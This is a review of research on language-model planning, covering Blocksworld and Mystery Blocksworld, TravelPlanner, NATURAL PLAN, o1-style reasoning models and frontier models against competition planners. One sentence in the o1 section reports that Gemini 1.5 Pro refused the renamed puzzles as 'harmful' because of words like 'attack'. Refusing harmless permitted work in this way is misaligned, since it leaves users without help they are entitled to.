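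GPT-4 Turbo solved almost none of the problems with one example in the prompt, and 43% with 200. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 35% with one example to 48% with 40, and adding more did not help. Neither model solved half the problems even with hundreds of examples, but these gains show that a test with a single example can badly underestimate what a model can do.

Fine-tuning raised the scores much further. Bohnet and colleagues trained a small model, Gemini 1.0 S, on optimal plans from the classical planner Fast Downward. The trained model solved 96% of problems with three to seven blocks, 93% with eight or nine, and 67% in a set with eight to 20. In the 2023 study, fine-tuned GPT-3 solved only about 20%. But that study trained on fewer than 1,000 problems, while the DeepMind training set for three to seven blocks had 25,500, and Gemini 1.0 S was a newer model.

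The scores for the bigger problems appear to come from training on problems of those sizes, so they don't show that the model can extend a procedure beyond the sizes it was trained on. Bohnet and colleagues tested unfamiliar sizes separately and report that the fine-tuned model did better on them than larger models with long prompts. They present their results as a challenge to the claim in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* that language models don't generalise.

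A verifier played no part in producing the answers, but a classical planner wrote every training plan.

### A stricter way of checking

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) revisited self-criticism in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, using models from October 2024. Their loop resembles the one from 2023. The model writes a plan, judges it, and tries again with its failed plans and criticisms in the prompt.

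The main change is in how the model checks a plan. In 2023, GPT-4 could give its verdict in any form. Here the prompt defined every action, and the model had to do in words what VAL does, action by action. This is close to the chain-of-thought format that did little to improve GPT-4's planning. That format may suit checking better, because checking a plan goes forward one step at a time and involves no choices.

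The percentages of Blocksworld problems that the models solved rose as follows:

| Model | Blocks | Without self-criticism | With self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3–5 | 49.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3–7 | 57.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3–5 | 68% | 89.5% |

The first and last rows use the 600 problems from *PlanBench*. The researchers drew the examples from matching training sets, so the test problems did not come from a larger size range than the examples.

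Much of Gemini 1.5 Pro's improvement came in the first round, but it kept improving over ten rounds. The researchers also had it judge each plan five times and take the majority verdict. With this change, it scored almost as well in Blocksworld as when VAL checked the plans in the loop. In Logistics, the model reached 93.2% on an easy set, but on a set with up to eight packages, self-criticism only raised its score from 18.9% to 32.8%.

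The validator VAL gave the model no feedback in the self-criticism runs. One version of the critique prompt included eight example plans with a verdict on each, and the researchers made sure these verdicts agreed with VAL's. Most experiments used a critique prompt without examples.

The researchers also tested the method on Mystery Blocksworld, mainly with deceptive names, and call their results with non-specific names "impressive". A gain there matters more than one in plain Blocksworld because GPT-4's checking had failed completely in the renamed version.

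Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), didn't improve in Blocksworld. So the better prompt helps only if the model is capable of following it.

### Learning to turn back

Worked examples usually contain only successful solutions. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that chain of thought is therefore poorly suited to planning, because it pushes a model along a single path when the problem may require exploring several or backtracking. In the paper's Game of 24 test, major models often imitated the style of the examples without reaching the right answer.

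In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained models on failed attempts as well. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. At each turn, it could write the next step, a final answer, or an instruction to go back to an earlier numbered step.

Training began with correct plans from a classical planner. The model generated its own continuations from points along those plans, and a checker labelled the failures. Each failed branch became a training example in which the right response was to return to the last good step. At test time, the model's own output determined when to turn back, and a program only removed the abandoned steps and left a short note about them.

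The untrained model solved no Blocksworld problems. It solved 29.4% after training on correct plans alone and 50.4% after training that also included failed branches. The gain is 21 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives 13. The training plans had at most 16 actions, while test problems needed up to 42. Success rates fell for both trained models as plans got longer, but the one trained with failed branches still had the higher rate.

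It is less clear that the model improved because it learned to recover. It solved about a quarter of the test problems that the other model did not, and going back helped in only about 11% of these. In most of the others, it got the plan right without going back. The extra training may have improved its ordinary steps, either because failures are informative or because it saw more examples.

Blocksworld may also be a poor test of recovery. It has no dead ends, because a planner can always put every block on the table and start again. The same researchers tested a smaller model on a hidden network of paths that did have dead ends. The model reached the goal in 76.5% of cases after training that included failures, compared with 3.8% after training only on correct paths.

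### Why the results differ

Problem size explains much of the disagreement about worked examples. The prompts in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* failed on towers several times taller than those in the examples, while the best scores in the replies come from problems of familiar size, so both sets of results can be right. *Search, Fail, Recover* is a partial exception. Its model solved some problems that needed longer plans than any in its training, but it failed on half the test set.

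Problem size can't explain the disagreement about self-criticism, because both sides used small Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also started from fairly similar scores, 40% and 49.8%. Self-criticism then added 15 points to GPT-4's score and almost 40 to Gemini's. The number of planning examples affects the starting score, but the gain depends more on whether the model can tell a good plan from a bad one. The later study used newer models and a much more careful checking procedure, and Gemma 2's failure suggests both were necessary.

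The 2023 finding that GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own plans does not hold for language models in general. Even GPT-4 may have been able to judge them well, since nobody in those experiments told it to check a plan action by action.

The training results show only that fine-tuning can make models good at Blocksworld, including small models that could barely plan before. These models were trained on thousands of Blocksworld problems, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a model can plan from rules it has just read, which Mystery Blocksworld was designed to test by changing the names. Both training methods also got their correct plans from a classical planner, so extending them to a new domain would require a program that can already solve problems in that domain.

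## Travel and calendar planning in ordinary language

Planning a holiday involves thousands of options and some unstated requirements, whereas Blocksworld has only four actions and the prompt states every rule. In 2024, two groups published tests based on everyday planning requests. TravelPlanner covers trips in the United States, and NATURAL PLAN covers trips, meetings and calendars. The models of that year did badly on both.

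### How TravelPlanner works

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 travel requests, 1,000 of which form the test set. A simple request is for a three-day trip from Gulfport to Charlotte in March 2022 on a budget of $1,800. A harder one is for a week in Georgia for two people who want to drive from Indianapolis, see three cities, have a flat or house to themselves, eat Indian food and spend at most $6,200.

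The model has six search tools, which cover cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. They draw on a fixed database of nearly four million records, almost all of them flights. The researchers assigned restaurants and rooms to cities at random and calculated air fares from distances, so remembering facts about the real cities doesn't help a model.

In one mode of the test, the model searches for information itself and then writes the plan. In the other, the researchers choose the cities and put all the necessary information in the prompt.

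A script checks the finished plan against two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints are the traveller's own demands about budget, room type, room rules, cuisine and transport. The eight commonsense constraints apply to every trip, although the request doesn't mention them. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint.

Graduate students wrote a valid plan for each request, so every request has a solution. Each plan took them about 12 minutes on average. The plans don't give a human pass rate, because the researchers only accepted ones that passed the script.

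### A plan with one mistake

Suppose a model answers the Gulfport request with a plan to fly to Charlotte, stay two nights in a private room, visit three museums and fly home. The flights cost $420, the room $600 and the meals $240, for a total of $1,260. But the room has a minimum stay of three nights.

| Constraint | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the plan exists in the database | Commonsense | Met |
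| No important information is missing | Commonsense | Met |
| Each day's activities are in that day's city | Commonsense | Met |
| The route between cities is reasonable | Commonsense | Met |
| No restaurant appears twice | Commonsense | Met |
| No attraction appears twice | Commonsense | Met |
| The means of transport are compatible | Commonsense | Met |
| The stay is long enough for the room's minimum | Commonsense | Broken |
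| The trip stays within budget | Hard | Met |

The plan fails even though it meets eight of the nine constraints. If a model made only this mistake in every plan, it would satisfy 87.5% of the commonsense constraints and all the hard ones, but its final pass rate would be zero.

Scattered mistakes add up here, as they do in tall towers of blocks. GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints when it was given the information. If its mistakes were independent, about 18% of its plans ($0.806^8$) would meet all eight constraints. The actual figure was 15.2%.

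All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for some of these constraints, since a traveller can't stay in a room they can't book. It makes less sense for the rule against repeating restaurants, since eating at the same café twice does no harm. The sample plan in the researchers' own prompt breaks this rule, with breakfast at the Olive Tree Cafe on day two and lunch there on day three.

### Why GPT-4 failed

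GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the original study, produced a passing plan for 0.6% of the test requests when it gathered the information itself and for 4.4% when the researchers supplied it.

Poor tool use explains part of the first result. For three-day trips, GPT-4-Turbo recorded 0.7 flight searches on average, although a return trip needs two. About a third of its plans used only real database entries, compared with over 70% when the prompt included the information. But even with the information in the prompt, it failed more than 95% of the requests, so tool use was not the main obstacle.

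Some of the remaining mistakes were reading errors, such as giving the outbound flight's number for the return flight. Others involved the budget, which GPT-4-Turbo kept to in only 25% to 37% of its plans, depending on the difficulty of the request. A planner has to add up the prices for the whole group and, if the total is too high, change earlier choices. The score doesn't show whether the model added wrongly or failed to look for a cheaper combination.

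In a smaller test, GPT-4-Turbo could look up the cost of each day's plan and received feedback on its failed attempts. The share of its plans that met all the hard constraints rose from 22% to 40%, so arithmetic may have been part of the problem. However, more plans broke commonsense constraints, and the final pass rate was 3.3%, no better than before.

The unstated rules were also a large obstacle. The basic prompt contained the instruction that "all details should align with commonsense", but no mention that the script would check minimum stays. GPT-4-Turbo met that constraint in only 29% to 37% of its plans, which alone would have kept its pass rate low. Xie and colleagues also tested a simple program that always chose the cheapest option. It met all the hard constraints more often than GPT-4-Turbo did. But it had no rule against choosing the same cheap restaurant for every meal, and it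 never met all the commonsense constraints, so it scored zero.

### NATURAL PLAN

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, removed tool use altogether. Their prompts contain the necessary flight connections, driving times or calendars, along with five solved examples. There are three tasks:

- In trip planning, the model has to find an order for visiting three to ten European cities, using only direct flights. The request gives the length of each stay and fixes some of the dates.
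- In meeting planning, it has to arrange a day in San Francisco so as to see as many friends as possible. Each friend is at one place for certain hours.
- In calendar scheduling, it has to find a time when everyone is free. If Gerald is busy from 10:30 to 11:00, 12:00 to 14:00 and 14:30 to 15:00, and Melissa from 9:00 to 9:30, 10:00 to 11:00 and 12:30 to 16:00, their earliest free half hour is at 9:30.

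An answer counts as correct only if its places, dates and times match the reference plan exactly. The original scores were:

| Model | Trip | Meeting | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4 | 31.1% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 39.1% | 48.9% |

Accuracy fell steeply as the problems grew. All five models scored below 5% on trips with ten cities, and below 10% when there were more than eight friends to meet. Ten cities can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, compared with six for three cities, so the search is much harder. A longer trip also has more flights and dates to get right, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Either or both could explain the falling scores. Calendar scores fell less as people or days were added, perhaps because the answer is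 still a single time slot.

In trip planning, a model also has to infer from the solved examples that each day of travel counts for both cities, because the rule isn't stated in the request. One request is for six days in Florence, five in Barcelona and five in Helsinki within 14 days. The stays add up to 16 days, so they fit only if the two travel days are each counted twice. The reference plan has Helsinki on days 1 to 5, Barcelona on days 5 to 9 and Florence on days 9 to 14.

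This may explain some of GPT-4o's very low score. In one printed answer, it made a three-day stay in Munich last from day 4 to day 7, and its eight-day trip ended on day 10. But seven of the ten wrong answers that Zheng and colleagues examined used flights that did not exist, which is a mistake no matter how you count days.

The rule also complicates the finding that models did worse after checking their own trip plans. The checking prompt had no solved examples. In the case the paper prints, GPT-4's check flagged as an error that the stays added up to more than 14 days, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's flagged that day 5 appeared twice. Both are also true of the reference plan.

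Another problem is that exact matching makes the 2024 scores somewhat too low. Zheng and colleagues tried to constrain each trip to one solution, but *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) reports many answers that met every constraint and still scored zero, for example because they visited the cities in a different order.

### Later results on TravelPlanner

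Newer models have improved on TravelPlanner on their own, but the highest scores come from systems that add something to the model. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested o3 and GPT-5 with search tools and a calculator in *Planner-R1*, and trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the task. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models pass the problem to a solver in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*. *TriFlow* (2025), which uses GPT-4o, and the method in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) both revise draft plans repeatedly. The second method uses Gemini 1.5 Pro for the problems it has not yet solved.

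| System | Type | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, information supplied | Model alone | 10.0% (validation set) |
| o3 | Model with search tools | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | Model with search tools | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-32B after training | Model with search tools | 56.9% |
| *TriFlow* | Repeated revision | 91.1% (validation set) |
| *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* | Repeated revision | 99.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus with a solver | Solver | 93.9% |
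| GPT-4 with a solver and an extra translation step | Solver | 97.0% |

GPT-5 met all the traveller's explicit demands in 71.1% of its plans, but met all the commonsense constraints in only 23.4%. About nine in ten of the plans that passed the commonsense checks also passed all the other checks. Its typical errors included serious ones, such as leaving out the journey home or inventing hotels, and minor ones, such as repeating a restaurant. Its low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that it could not plan around a traveller's requests.

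Training helped most with the commonsense constraints. Before training, Qwen3-32B passed 0.6% of the requests. Zhu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on 180 requests, using rewards based on the same constraints as the test. After one of the shorter training runs, 78.5% of its plans met all the commonsense constraints, far more than GPT-5's, but only 55.1% met all the hard constraints, fewer than GPT-5's. The model had apparently learned the unstated commonsense rules rather than become better at planning in general. Longer training raised its score on NATURAL PLAN trips only from 11.3% to 19.5%.

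In the solver systems, the language model turns the request into program code with variables, such as the day of each journey, and conditions on their values. An SMT solver, rather than the model, then searches for values that satisfy all the conditions, or proves that there are none. Hao and colleagues wrote prompt examples showing the model how to encode the constraints, so it didn't have to guess the rules. With this help, even GPT-4 reached 90.2% on the test set without the extra translation step. It evidently understood the requests well enough, and its failures when working alone came mostly from later stages or from rules it did not know.

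### Later results on NATURAL PLAN

On NATURAL PLAN, some newer models do very well without a solver. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, compared models working alone with a system in which the same model writes the problem in PDDL and a classical planner solves it:

| System | Trip | Meeting | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.4% | 84.4% | 93.0% |
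| Gemini 3 Flash with a planner | 98.0% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 5.3% | 85.3% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with a planner | 3.3% | 81.3% | 85.3% |

These figures are rough. Each comes from three runs of 50 problems, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answers agreed with the reference plans. When it judged the same answers again, the scores changed by up to 12 percentage points.

That can't explain the gap between 98% and 5% on trips. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted a travel day only towards the city of departure, and GPT-5.4 probably did the same. Under that rule, stays totalling 16 days don't fit into a 14-day trip. A classical planner can't correct this error because it works from the rules the model wrote down.

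La Malfa and colleagues also point out that these tasks are closer to constraint satisfaction than to classical planning. The model only has to choose dates and places that fit together. Gemini 3 Flash's scores on NATURAL PLAN therefore don't show that it can handle problems like Sussman's anomaly, in which achieving one goal undoes another.

Newer travel tests are still difficult. In *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests. It avoided invented facts in 94.9% of cases, and 86.3% of its plans were physically possible, but only 50.7% met all of the traveller's stated and unstated needs.

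## Reasoning models on Blocksworld and planning-competition tasks

Language models remained poor at classical planning problems until OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024. Within a week, the Arizona State group had tested both on the 600 Blocksworld problems it had given GPT-4. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported the first results (LRM stands for "large reasoning model"). A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added Logistics and other domains.

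### o1 on the PlanBench problems

Ordinary language models had improved since 2023, but only on the plain version of Blocksworld. The researchers prompted most models both with and without a worked example, and these are the better scores:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210/600 | 26/600 |
| GPT-4o | 213/600 | 5/600 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241/600 | 5/600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346/600 | 19/600 |
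| Claude 3 Opus | 356/600 | 8/600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376/600 | 21/600 |
| o1-mini | 340/600 | 115/600 |
| o1-preview | 587/600 | 317/600 |

Llama 3.1 405B was the best ordinary model on plain Blocksworld, solving 62.6% of the problems, compared with 97.8% for o1-preview. On Mystery Blocksworld, none of the newer ordinary models beat GPT-4's old score of 26. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the renamed problems and claimed that answering would be harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

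o1-mini solved fewer plain problems than Llama 3.1 405B but more than five times as many Mystery problems. Among the ordinary models, higher scores in plain Blocksworld had not brought higher scores in the renamed version. So o1's training seems to have added something that the ordinary models lacked.

o1-preview still lost almost half of its successes when the names changed. A worked example didn't help, since it solved 247 Mystery problems with one and 317 without. The researchers also suspected that o1 might have met the Mystery vocabulary in its training data, so they replaced it with fresh random strings. o1-preview then solved 224 of the 600 problems (37.3%) and o1-mini 3.5%, where earlier models had solved none. The lower score doesn't prove that the old vocabulary had leaked, because the new prompts were also in PDDL instead of English, and that change alone had cost GPT-4 many of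 its solutions.

Results on Logistics were similar. o1-preview solved 94% of the 200 plain problems and 52% of the problems with random names. GPT-4 had solved 14% of the plain ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran a small experiment that helps explain GPT-4's failure in Mystery Blocksworld. They told GPT-4 in the prompt how to translate the new words back into Blocksworld terms. If only the vocabulary had confused it, GPT-4 should then have scored close to the 35% it reached in the plain version, but it reached only 10%. This counts against the idea that GPT-4 had a usable picture of the blocks and merely failed to connect it to the new words. The result is not decisive, because GPT-4 had to translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back in one answer, and the extra steps may have lowered its score.

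### Longer problems and impossible ones

The 600 test problems need 2 to 16 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues added 110 plain Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview solved 23.6% of these problems, mostly those needing fewer than 28 steps.

A constant chance of error at each step can't explain such a steep fall. Take the assumption that makes o1-preview look most error-prone, namely that every one of the 600 easier problems needed only two steps. A success rate of 97.8% would then mean an error rate of about 1.1% per step, and the success rate on 40-step plans would be

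$$0.978^{40/2} \approx 0.64.$$

The actual figure was much lower, even though most of the longer problems needed fewer than 40 steps. Either each step gets harder when there are more blocks to track, or o1-preview ran out of reasoning tokens. The second explanation is plausible because the number of hidden reasoning tokens it used rose with plan length and then levelled off, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped the number in this early version.

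Unlike GPT-4, whose successes had no clear relation to plan length, o1-preview fails more often on problems that need longer plans. It also does more work on those problems, and both patterns make it behave more like a system that searches.

A planner should also be able to recognise that a goal is impossible. The researchers took 100 of the easier problems and added one more "on" fact to each goal so that no plan could satisfy it. In the three-block problem with A on B and B on C, for example, adding "C on A" would close a circle. o1-preview answered as follows:

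| Answer | Blocksworld | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the problem was impossible | 27% | 16% |
| Gave an empty plan without explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Gave a full plan, which could not work | 54% | 79% |

Even if the empty plans counted as correct, o1-preview would have identified fewer than half of the impossible problems. With random names, it also labelled 11.5% of the 600 solvable problems impossible. That is about 69 incorrect labels against 16 correct ones, so when it labelled a problem in this set impossible, it was usually wrong. It never made this error in plain Blocksworld.

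Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 was far better than any earlier model, but because of these results they called its performance "still far from robust". Its accuracy depended on the length of the plan and on the names used in the problem, and o1 did not guarantee that any particular plan was right.

### What o1's plans cost

Ordinary models take about the same time on easy and hard problems if the answers are equally long. Reasoning models write more when a problem is harder, and OpenAI charged for o1's hidden reasoning as well as its visible answer. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, $1.80 with GPT-4 and $0.44 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent $1,897.55 on the o1 experiments in less than a week.

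o1-preview took 40 seconds on average for a plain Blocksworld problem, 83 for a Mystery problem and 111 for one with random names. Fast Downward solved all the problems in a fraction of a second each on a personal computer, whatever the names were. The average was 0.265 seconds in the first paper and 0.12 in the second, so o1-preview was between 150 and 900 times slower, depending on the version of the problem.

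*A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, argues that accuracy alone is misleading. It reports a case study in which other ways of spending more computation on each problem did as well as o1 for the same money. That result can't hold for every model, because one o1-preview answer cost as much as 23 GPT-4 answers, and GPT-4 with up to 25 tries and a verifier had solved smaller shares of both Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld problems than o1-preview did with one try.

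The group also put o1 in a loop with an outside verifier, which raised o1's scores further and ensured that every plan the combined system accepted was valid.

### Other tests of early reasoning models

Independent studies agreed that o1 was an advance but found weaknesses that Blocksworld does not reveal. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it on domains with many constraints, such as mixing drinks (Barman), and on spatial domains, such as Floortile, in which robots paint a floor. o1-preview followed the constraints better than GPT-4, but its plans often contained redundant steps, and it did worse on the spatial domains.

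Models that wrote a long chain of thought did not always plan better. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared the average number of executable steps in a plan with the average total. The share was 73.4% for o1, 67.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, and 51.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. All of Fast Downward's steps were executable. This measure is more lenient than VAL's, since a plan can be fully executable and still miss the goal.

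Open-weight reasoning models also varied widely in how well they coped with new names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested several on 300 Blocksworld puzzles and a disguised version of the same puzzles. Two had been trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On the disguised puzzles, accuracy fell from 81% to 8% for one and from 66% to 10% for the other, although both wrote about four times as much. QwQ-32B did well on both versions, typically using 15,000 to 20,000 tokens when it solved a disguised puzzle.

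### Frontier models against competition planners

Five-block Blocksworld problems could no longer separate the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) instead tested models on tasks as large as those in competitions for classical planners. They first posted the study in November 2025 and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some tasks needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files for the domain and the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It could not use tools, so it could not run a search program. It had one attempt at each task, and the plan validator VAL checked the answer.

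Three classical planners worked on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. They were LAMA and two winners from 2023, Scorpion Maidu (satisficing track) and DecStar (agile track, which rewards speed). The language models then attempted all the tasks again with random strings in place of every name. The planners' scores don't depend on names, so they are the same in both columns:

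| System | Plain tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245/360 | 231/360 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233/360 | 203/360 |
| GPT-5 | 205/360 | 152/360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161/360 | 142/360 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157/360 | 93/360 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20/360 | 0/360 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0/360 | 0/360 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234/360 | 234/360 |
| DecStar | 227/360 | 227/360 |
| LAMA | 204/360 | 204/360 |

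Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more plain tasks than any of the planners, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan, at least if planning means producing valid plans for such problems. The models also worked directly from PDDL, the notation in which GPT-4 had done worst.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out four months apart in 2025, but GPT-5, a reasoning model, solved ten times as many plain tasks as GPT-4.1, an ordinary model. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning is the likely cause of the jump. That explanation also fits the difference between o1 and the ordinary models of 2024.

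After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.7% fewer problems, GPT-5 25.9% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 40.8% fewer. In the 2023 test, which used far smaller problems, GPT-4 solved nearly 90% fewer. So the objection that a model succeeds only because it knows what "stack" and "clear" mean applies much less to Gemini 3.1 Pro, though its drop shows that the original names still help it a little.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show that it is the better planner. Each model had one attempt per task, and some differences between runs look like chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, solved 31 tasks in one domain with the normal names and 41 when random strings replaced them. Also, choosing the best of the three classical planners for each domain in hindsight would give a total of 253 solved tasks.

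### Strong and weak domains

The totals hide large differences between the eight domains. There were 45 tasks in each:

| Domain | What the plan has to achieve | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
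| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern with several robots | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors in a lift | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet and send back the data | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
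| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more tasks. It solved 25 fewer in the other six domains. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the models do especially well when a plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

Spanner shows why this can favour a language model. The agent walks along a one-way path to the gate, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. Someone who reads the rules will see that the agent should pick up every spanner on the way. A planner that estimates distances by ignoring delete effects can miss this, because it treats a used spanner as still usable, so one seems enough for all the nuts. The agent can then arrive at the gate with too few spanners and no way back. This is a likely reason for LAMA's score of 15.

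Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning suggests that in Blocksworld it often followed the simple procedure of putting every block on the table first. This procedure requires no search, but the model has to keep track of hundreds of blocks without error. The Blocksworld scores are therefore better evidence that the model can execute long plans accurately than that it can find clever ones. This is still a large change from GPT-4, which had a serious weakness in execution.

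Miconic is simpler still, because the lift can fetch and deliver one passenger after another. The classical planners solved all 45 tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine and GPT-5 on ten. The largest tasks have hundreds of passengers, so these failures probably have more to do with plan length than with search. GPT-5 did produce one valid plan with 1,729 steps. LAMA's longest Miconic plan had 1,438, so at least 291 of GPT-5's steps were unnecessary.

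Sokoban is hard in a different way because the agent can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless push can make the task impossible. No simple routine avoids this, and a planner has to explore alternatives. All the systems struggled with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved 15 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu, the best planner, solved 22. o1-preview had solved only 12.7% of Sokoban tasks in an earlier test by Valmeekam and colleagues.

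The possibility of getting stuck probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Robots can also get stuck in Floortile, because they can't cross tiles they have painted, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners there. But a Floortile robot can avoid getting stuck by painting the far end first and backing away, and Sokoban has no such general method.

The models did worst relative to the planners in Rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and the planners solved between 28 and 34. These tasks can't be very hard to search, given how well the planners did. Corrêa and colleagues don't explain the gap. One plausible cause is the amount of detail in the plans, which may have to coordinate up to 29 rovers as they travel, take samples and photographs, and transmit data. LAMA's longest plan had 1,194 steps. Unfamiliar names don't explain the gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many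 Rovers tasks when the names were replaced with random strings.

### Recognising a disguised domain

The tasks were new, so the models can't simply have memorised their solutions. But the domains are public, and a model could have read about them in training. Even thorough renaming leaves the structure of the rules intact, and a model may recognise that structure.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the planning domain behind the random strings. In the reasoning that Google makes visible, it inferred, for example, that a grid with objects that can only be pushed must be Sokoban. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

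A model that recognises a domain can use a method it remembers, such as putting all the blocks on the table, as well as the rules. It still has to work out the plan for a new task.

If Gemini 3.1 Pro depended on recognition, renaming should have hurt it most in the four domains it failed to identify. Adding up the scores shows that it did not:

| Model | Four recognised domains, plain and obfuscated | Change | Other four domains, plain and obfuscated | Change |
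|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 and 97 | −7% | 141 and 134 | −5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 and 91 | −13% | 128 and 112 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 73 and 43 | −41% | 132 and 109 | −17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 and 12 | −76% | 107 and 81 | −24% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in each group. Corrêa and colleagues conclude from the small losses in the unrecognised domains that the model does more than recall known domains. The figures support this conclusion, since it solved 134 of 180 tasks whose domain it never named.

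GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both lost far more in the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised. In Blocksworld alone, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 to 3, a drop much like that of the smaller models trained on its reasoning. These domains may therefore be harder to handle without meaningful names. If so, recognising them could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro lost so little there. Or the Gemini models may just be better at working with arbitrary symbols.

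A new domain with rules unlike those of any published one would be a better test than another renamed domain. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses five domains, some new and others familiar, such as Blocksworld and Gripper. It describes its 50 tasks to the model in ordinary language and also examines whether models abstain when a task has no solution.

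### What the competition tasks leave out

Corrêa and colleagues tested only satisficing planning, and report that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning. They also did not test whether the models can recognise impossible problems, a task on which o1-preview had done poorly.

When a classical planner fails, it normally runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model can return a plan that looks fine but doesn't work. VAL can catch such plans, so the lack of a guarantee that the model's plans are correct matters less in these domains than in everyday planning, where there is often no program to check them. Even with VAL, the model isn't guaranteed to find a plan when one exists.

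The classical planners still use far fewer computing resources. They ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Its small drop in performance on the obfuscated tasks therefore understates how much harder they were for it, and some of the failures may have happened because it ran out of tokens.

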